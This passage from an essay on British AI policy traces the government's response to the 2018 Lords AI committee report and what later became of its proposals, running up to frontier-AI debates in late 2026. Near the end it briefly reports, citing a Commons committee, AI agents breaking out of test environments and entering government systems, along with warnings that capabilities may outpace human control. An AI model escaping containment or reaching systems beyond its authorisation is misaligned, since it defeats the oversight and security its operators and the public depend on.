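On this point, ministers came closest to accepting one of the committee's criticisms. They promised to consider governance structures "that would include representation of those individuals and organisations concerned". But organisations were already represented, since they would be writing the agreements. Ministers also did not say how much power individuals would have. If a hospital trust wanted to share scans with an insurer, a patient representative with a veto could stop it, but patients who were only consulted could not. The committee had not chosen between consultation and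 a veto either.

Ministers did not address the committee's related request that the Information Commissioner's Office be given powers to review important data agreements before public bodies signed them. Such reviews would have given hospitals an experienced regulator's support in negotiating with large technology companies, which the Royal Free's dealings with DeepMind suggested they needed. The ministers' reply instead discussed the commercial value of public data and fair access to it.

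### The growth fund

The committee wanted a growth fund because it thought British AI companies were easy to start but hard to expand. DeepMind had been sold to Google, VocalIQ to Apple, SwiftKey to Microsoft and Magic Pony to Twitter. The Royal Society worried that British companies were being sold before they reached their full potential. But Eileen Burbidge, an investor, said there was "no shortage of capital" at any stage of a company's life.

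The committee agreed with those who saw a shortage. It wanted the government to reserve part of a new £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank for small and medium-sized AI companies. The precedent was the Green Investment Bank, which the government had created in 2012 to finance environmental projects. By March 2017 that bank had committed £3.4 billion of its own money and attracted £8.6 billion from private investors. The bank was an imperfect model because the National Audit Office found that ministers had never set clear criteria for judging its environmental effects.

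Ministers refused to reserve any of the fund for a particular technology because, they wrote, it was "sector agnostic and demand-led". Private fund managers would propose investments and the bank would choose among them.

This explains how the fund worked, but not why it had to work that way. The government had designed it, and had just announced a package of support for AI in particular. A better argument for neutrality was that any company seeking cheap capital would have had a reason to claim "a substantive AI component", which was what the committee wanted to support. Jerry Fishenden had warned that companies would drop the AI label to escape regulation, and a fund reserved for AI companies would have created the opposite incentive.

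In this dispute the committee wanted more support for the industry than the government did, so their disagreements were not simply about ethics versus growth.

### The summit and the annual report

The committee had recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019, where governments, companies, academics and civil society would develop a common ethical framework. It feared an AI "arms race" in which countries neglected safety and ethics, and thought Britain could not prevent one alone. Ministers gave a single answer to this recommendation and a broader conclusion about Britain's place in the world. They wrote that the country's new AI bodies would show "global leadership on AI" and then described the Sector Deal, but did not mention a summit.

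Perhaps the government preferred to work through existing institutions. Theresa May had said at Davos that Britain would join the World Economic Forum's new council on AI. But if this was the reason, the government could easily have said so. Its response also gave two figures for the newly allocated money in the Sector Deal, first up to £525 million and later up to £603 million, without explaining the difference. The amount from existing budgets changed by about as much in the other direction, so the total hardly changed.

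The committee also wanted an annual report to Parliament on AI policy and on progress with its own recommendations. It had studied earlier British AI programmes and concluded that such policies could fail to deliver their benefits without clear objectives and evaluation. Ministers replied that AI policy followed the standard reporting arrangements for the Industrial Strategy, which they might update once the Centre and the AI Council existed. The Office for AI's duties would "depend on the outcomes of these decisions". Ministers did not commit to reporting to Parliament. This was a particular problem for the nine recommendations involving the Centre, because members would have to find out for themselves how the Centre had handled them.

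### The Lords debate

*Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2018) announced that the House would hold a debate, which took place almost five months later, on 19 November. Clement-Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, gave the government "a mixed scorecard". He welcomed its acceptance that public trust depended on an ethical approach, its support for letting people move their data between services, and the Centre's first two studies, on bias and on targeting messages at small groups.

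He was less happy with several departments. He said the health department had given only "qualified acceptance" to transparency, the education department had been "defensive" about skills shortages, and the Ministry of Defence's position on weapons was "deeply worrying". He asked whether the Centre would have the resources it needed and whether it would deliver a national ethical framework. His PoliticsHome article for the day of the debate, *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, called the government's start on AI policy "reasonable" but asked for more ambition.

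Other members pressed ministers on what they had left out. The Bishop of Oxford, who had served on the committee, listed the five principles and said it would be good to see the government "affirm this afternoon" its support for them. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, raised the definition of autonomous weapons, on which UN experts had failed to agree for several years. The experts had again recommended meeting the following year. According to Hansard, he predicted that their discussion "will never end" and called for a full parliamentary inquiry. Lord Kakkar, a professor of surgery, praised a system for reading eye scans that DeepMind had developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital, but asked who would be legally liable when doctors relied on such systems.

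Lord Hollick, another committee member, said that Google had just absorbed DeepMind's health business, although DeepMind had said when the committee visited that Google had promised to keep the business within DeepMind and in London. If his account was right, it was a reason to doubt voluntary commitments.

Baroness Rock, a member of the committee, was less critical. She accepted the refusal to reserve money for AI companies and expected the British Business Bank to consider them seriously anyway. Lord Stevenson was blunter, saying in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) that the response as a whole "does not quite match up to the quality of the report".

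Lord Henley, a junior business minister, replied for the government. Clement-Jones had organised his speech around five threads, with ethics uniting the other four. Henley (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, acknowledged these threads and the five principles, but arranged his answer under the four themes of the Hall–Pesenti review. He therefore treated governance and ethics as part of "uptake", as Hall and Pesenti had. He did not affirm the principles. He said that the Centre would publish its strategy the following spring and that he expected it to consider regulation and ethics.

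Henley also warned against regulating too early. He recalled that governments had once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car, and had then found that this held back the industry. This was an odd argument to use against a committee that had also opposed a general AI law and had asked for a voluntary code. He said that the government continued to engage internationally on autonomous weapons and that he "would not want to go much further than that". He mentioned DeepMind only as one of the big names based in Britain, and did not address its transfer to Google.

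He admitted that he did not have time to do justice to the report, and guessed that the government had earned "five or six out of 10" for its response, or perhaps a little more because Clement-Jones was generous. Clement-Jones closed by asking that another select committee return to the subject, since Parliament needed "the means of scrutiny". The House then agreed to a motion that took note of the report but did not commit ministers to any action.

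## What became of the proposals

Clement-Jones asked for further scrutiny in November 2018 and got it two years later. The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, brought back members of his original committee and published a short follow-up report on 18 December 2020. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the committee found "a clear consensus that ethical AI is the only sustainable way forward". It wanted ministers to move from deciding on ethical principles to building them into systems.

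That was optimistic, because most companies and governments could agree by 2020 that AI should be fair, but not on whether a system like COMPAS was. Someone still had to decide what such words meant in particular cases, and the committee had intended the AI Code to settle much of that.

### The AI Code

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never issued the code. In 2020 the Liaison Committee asked the Centre for national standards in two parts, one for developing AI ethically and one for policymakers and businesses that used AI.

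The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* of 22 February 2021 pointed to an ethics framework and a guide to using AI, both written for the public sector, and said ministers were "considering what the Centre for Data Ethics' future functions should be". The functions they had in mind were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions. Ministers had put off the question of a code in 2018 because they were still setting up the Centre, and less than three years later they were reconsidering its role. The law firm Slaughter and May seems right to call the reply non-committal in *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*.

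In 2021 the Centre and another government office developed a standard for how public bodies publish information about the algorithms they use, which was the closest the Centre came to a code. Clement-Jones complained in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022) that there seemed to be no way to make public bodies comply. Ministers made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. It does not apply to companies, and a department can meet it by accurately describing a bad system.

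### Two lists of principles

In March 2023 ministers published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five new principles for regulators to interpret in their own sectors. The committee had written its principles for organisations that would sign a code.

| Lords committee, 2018 | White paper, 2023 |
|---|---|
| The common good and benefit of humanity | No counterpart |
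| Intelligibility | Appropriate transparency and explainability |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| No diminishing of data rights or privacy | No separate principle, though fairness includes respect for legal rights |
| A right to education | No counterpart |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive | No ban, though "safety, security and robustness" covers some of the same harms |
| No counterpart | Accountability and governance |
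| No counterpart | Contestability and redress |

The word "appropriate" largely settles the 2018 argument about diagnosis in the health department's favour, because it lets a regulator accept less explanation where the risks or benefits justify it. The last two rows improve on the committee's list. A defendant whom a system has wrongly rated as dangerous needs to know who is responsible and how to challenge the rating, and the committee's principles provide for neither.

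The Lords list probably did not shape the later one. Ministers built on principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had agreed in 2019, which also cover transparency, robustness and accountability. Fairness and some version of intelligibility appear in almost every list of this kind. The two documents have more in common on how to regulate. The law firm Wiggin's *AI Governance* quotes ministers as wanting to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules", and the committee had opposed "blanket AI-specific regulation". But ministers already held that view in 2018, so the similarity suggests agreement more than influence.

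Neither list has legal force as a set of principles. Ministers expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the white paper's principles after a trial period, but did not do so. Some of the lists' content is in data protection law, most of which was already on its way when the committee reported.

Parliament changed that law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, but they must let people contest the decisions and request human intervention. It treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an employer cannot avoid the safeguards by having someone approve every result without looking. This only partly answers Michael Veale's 2017 objection, because the safeguards still do not cover software that advises a social worker who makes the decision herself, however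 much the advice influences her.

### A law on AI, still to come

In January 2025 the government accepted that AI-specific legislation was needed. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Almost two years later there is still no such law. In September 2026 a government spokesperson said only that ministers "should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, as quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons business committee the same month that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that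 the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

In October 2026 ministers took a small step towards regulating AI by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament has not yet passed the bill. Ministers now want international agreement before a dedicated AI law, and they hope to get it while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2 December 2026).

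In 2018 the Lords committee rejected a general law "at this stage" without explaining how to tell when that stage was over. Two parliamentary committees have now decided that it is over. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new law and an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The Joint Committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) includes among the main risks discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of an effective remedy, all of which the Lords had heard about in 2017.

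The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more concerned with the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the British framework. For example, nobody has a statutory power to examine a model, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The committee praised the work that government researchers had done with companies' voluntary cooperation, but pointed out that such cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

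This gives some support to Mike Lynch, who had told the Lords that voluntary measures could not work, though it is not a full test of his view because the voluntary scheme the Lords proposed never existed. Companies have cooperated with government testers without such a scheme, so Eileen Burbidge was right that they sometimes see an advantage in good behaviour. But if a company and the testers disagree about whether a model is safe, the company can release it anyway.

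### What happened to the four bodies

The AI Council is the clearest example of a body created because of the review. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019) lists its 21 members, including Hall, Kriti Sharma (who had taken Sage's principles to developers) and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The Council's main product was a roadmap in January 2021 that called for a national AI strategy. The Liaison Committee had asked for a five-year strategy a few weeks earlier, and ministers published a ten-year one that September. They wound up the Council in 2023. Hall told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that her review "effectively led to" the strategy and the Council. She is plainly right about the Council, and her claim about the strategy is fair if the Lords get some of the credit.

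The Office for AI, which had supported the Council and managed the Sector Deal, moved into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023 and soon lost its separate identity there. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the same department, in February 2024. Ministers never gave the Centre the basis in statute that the Liaison Committee had wanted, which would have made it harder for them to absorb or rename it.

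Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) reported in July that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had decided to close the department. By September the AI minister was working from the Cabinet Office.

Only the Alan Turing Institute survives under its own name. In 2025, ministers pressed it to concentrate on defence and security, staff complained about its management, and its chief executive announced her departure. An academic review has since found the institute to be on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). People in industry already doubted its effectiveness when Pesenti gave evidence in 2017. Hall and Pesenti had given it a national role without a budget, partly to avoid creating a second institute, but in 2023 the government created one to test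 frontier AI.

The Liaison Committee also thought that a Cabinet committee should coordinate so many bodies, but ministers did not agree to one in 2021. On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he attributed his concern to how fast frontier models were improving. The Lords can claim to have had the idea first, but their recommendation probably did not lead to the new committee.

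### Training and investment

The review had its most direct effect on training. In February 2019 ministers announced 16 doctoral centres that would produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, or 200 a year, the minimum Hall and Pesenti had asked for. In June they added 2,500 places on conversion courses, with up to 1,000 scholarships, though Hall and Pesenti had only asked universities to look into such degrees. The Turing fellowships started more slowly. The Sector Deal promised a first cohort of ten, but the institute had appointed five by the autumn of 2019, and a second scheme worth £20 million followed for 15 more. The government might have paid for some of this without the review, but the schemes match its recommendations closely enough that the review deserves most of the credit.

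In 2018 ministers rejected the Lords' proposal to reserve part of the British Business Bank's new fund for AI companies, because the fund was neutral between sectors. In April 2026 Sarah Edwards, chairing the hearing at which Hall appeared, mentioned that the government had recently announced "targeted support for AI companies through the British Business Bank". The change came eight years later and followed a worldwide investment boom, so it is better evidence that the earlier refusal was a choice than that the Lords persuaded anyone.

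### The data trust pilots

The Office for AI paid for early work on data trusts through the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation that promotes access to data. The institute ran three pilots and published its findings in April 2019:

- With the charity WRAP and food companies, it examined whether a trust could help them track waste. Britain's retailers and manufacturers discard an estimated 100,000 tonnes of edible food a year.
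- With conservation charities, it looked at sharing wildlife data from around the world. Photographs could train software that helps border officers recognise illegal animal products, and sound recordings could train software to detect gunshots.
- In the London borough of Greenwich, it explored using shared data to improve public services.

Ministers reported "huge demand" for data trusts and several potential benefits, such as lower costs and fairer control over data. The pilots covered only the scoping and design of a trust, so they could show that organisations were interested, but not that a working trust would lead them to share more data or that the people described in the data would trust it.

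The institute also changed what a data trust was. Hall and Pesenti had meant a reusable framework of agreements that need not be a legal entity. According to the UK government, the ODI defined it as a legal structure providing "independent fiduciary stewardship" of data, meaning that the stewards must put the beneficiaries' interests before their own. This partly answered the Lords' complaint that nobody represented the people whose data was used, but it also made data trusts more expensive. A hospital and a start-up can adapt a template contract in a few weeks, whereas an independent steward needs staff, money and insurance, and must be prepared to refuse requests from the organisations that fund it.

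Hall and Pesenti's cheaper version did not appear either. In 2021 an AI Council working group and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, were still looking for "a repeatable legal framework". In May 2022 Clement-Jones told the Lords that there had been "too little recent progress" and asked for guidance on legal structures. Data trusts have not become a normal way of sharing data for AI in Britain. Hall did not mention them when she listed for MPs in 2026 what her review had led to.

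### Guidance on explaining decisions

The proposal for an explanation framework was more successful. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020, following a recommendation in the review and a commitment in the Sector Deal. It sets out six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, and the data behind it. A rejected loan applicant may need the reasons, while someone who wants to complain may have more need to know who is responsible.

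To prepare the guidance, the two organisations helped to run citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. Jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanation when AI was diagnosing a stroke or matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanation mattered at least as much as accuracy. They distinguished between uses of AI more than the committee or ministers had. In 2018 the committee had wanted a full explanation wherever AI could substantially affect someone's life, and ministers had extended their objection from medicine to AI in general.

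The guidance is advisory. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from the Information Commissioner's Office's code of practice on AI, which was still to come. The code may be the closest equivalent to the Lords' AI Code, although it will come from a regulator and concern data protection.

### Autonomous weapons

The Ministry of Defence said in 2018 that it had "no plans to change the definition" of an autonomous system, but by February 2021 Britain had adopted NATO's. That definition depends on whether the system pursues goals in a changing situation by a "potentially unpredictable course of action". It does not require the system to understand anyone's intent, so the committee's main complaint no longer applied. Ministers said they had made the change to align with allies, and they did not credit the Lords.

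However, the committee had wanted a definition of autonomous weapons, and the ministry told the Liaison Committee that it had "no operative definition" of them. The Harpy drone remains hard to classify. NATO calls a system automated rather than autonomous if it follows fixed rules to a predictable result, and the drone's makers could argue that it does this when it flies at whatever radar it detects. Under the American definition, it would still count as an autonomous weapon.

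### The summit: London 2019 and Bletchley Park 2023

The committee had asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019, but none took place by then. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held one at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there.

The summit's guest list was roughly what the committee had wanted, with governments, companies, academics and some civil society groups, although over 100 organisations and campaigners, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the people most affected by AI had been left out. The summit's purpose was much narrower than the common ethical framework for AI in general that the committee wanted. Sunak's officials defined AI safety broadly, as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*), but focused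 the summit on frontier systems that people might misuse or fail to control.

Sunak convened the Bletchley summit a year after the release of ChatGPT and five years after the Lords recommendation, which ministers had never answered. The recommendation seems unlikely to have been the cause. The committee can fairly claim to have foreseen the need, since it had warned of an arms race in which countries neglected safety. But at a later summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that was closer to what the committee had in mind than anything agreed at Bletchley.

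### Mundane risks and the AI Security Institute

At Bletchley Sunak also announced an AI Safety Institute to test powerful models and study their dangers. It grew out of a government taskforce chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth, who had appeared that September before another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee (*Large language models*, 2023). In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of the Lords' main concerns in 2018, and they had mostly set aside the institute's central subject. The institute did not result from the Hall–Pesenti review or the Lords report. Hall attributes it to the Bletchley summit, and Burnham credits Sunak.

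The institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. The institute's researchers remain "highly uncertain" but believe that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The Straits Times reports in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

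In 2018 the Lords committee called the real risks "far more mundane", and it was right about many of the risks it named. It had worried about automated crime, and Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But the committee was wrong to treat mundane risks as a reason to neglect the others. The Commons business committee described AI agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Those incidents are less dramatic than a machine takeover, but they are failures of control, which the Lords' five principles did not address.

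Hall is still sceptical of the most urgent warnings. She told MPs in April 2026 that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" to sell their products, and that there was time to develop ways of measuring risk because the technology was "not moving as quickly as they tell us". Companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but the institute does not sell AI, and its warning in November was based partly on evidence that development was accelerating. Hall also called it the best institute of its kind in the world, so even people who share her suspicion of the companies should give its judgement some weight.

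Burnham has proposed four principles for an agreement at the G20, which he calls the Manchester Compact. The first is human control. Another, that AI should be a force for good, is close to the Lords' principle of the common good and just as vague. He also calls for transparency about the risks that developers know of, whereas the Lords were concerned with the reasons behind a system's decisions. Finally, he proposes that independent experts check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
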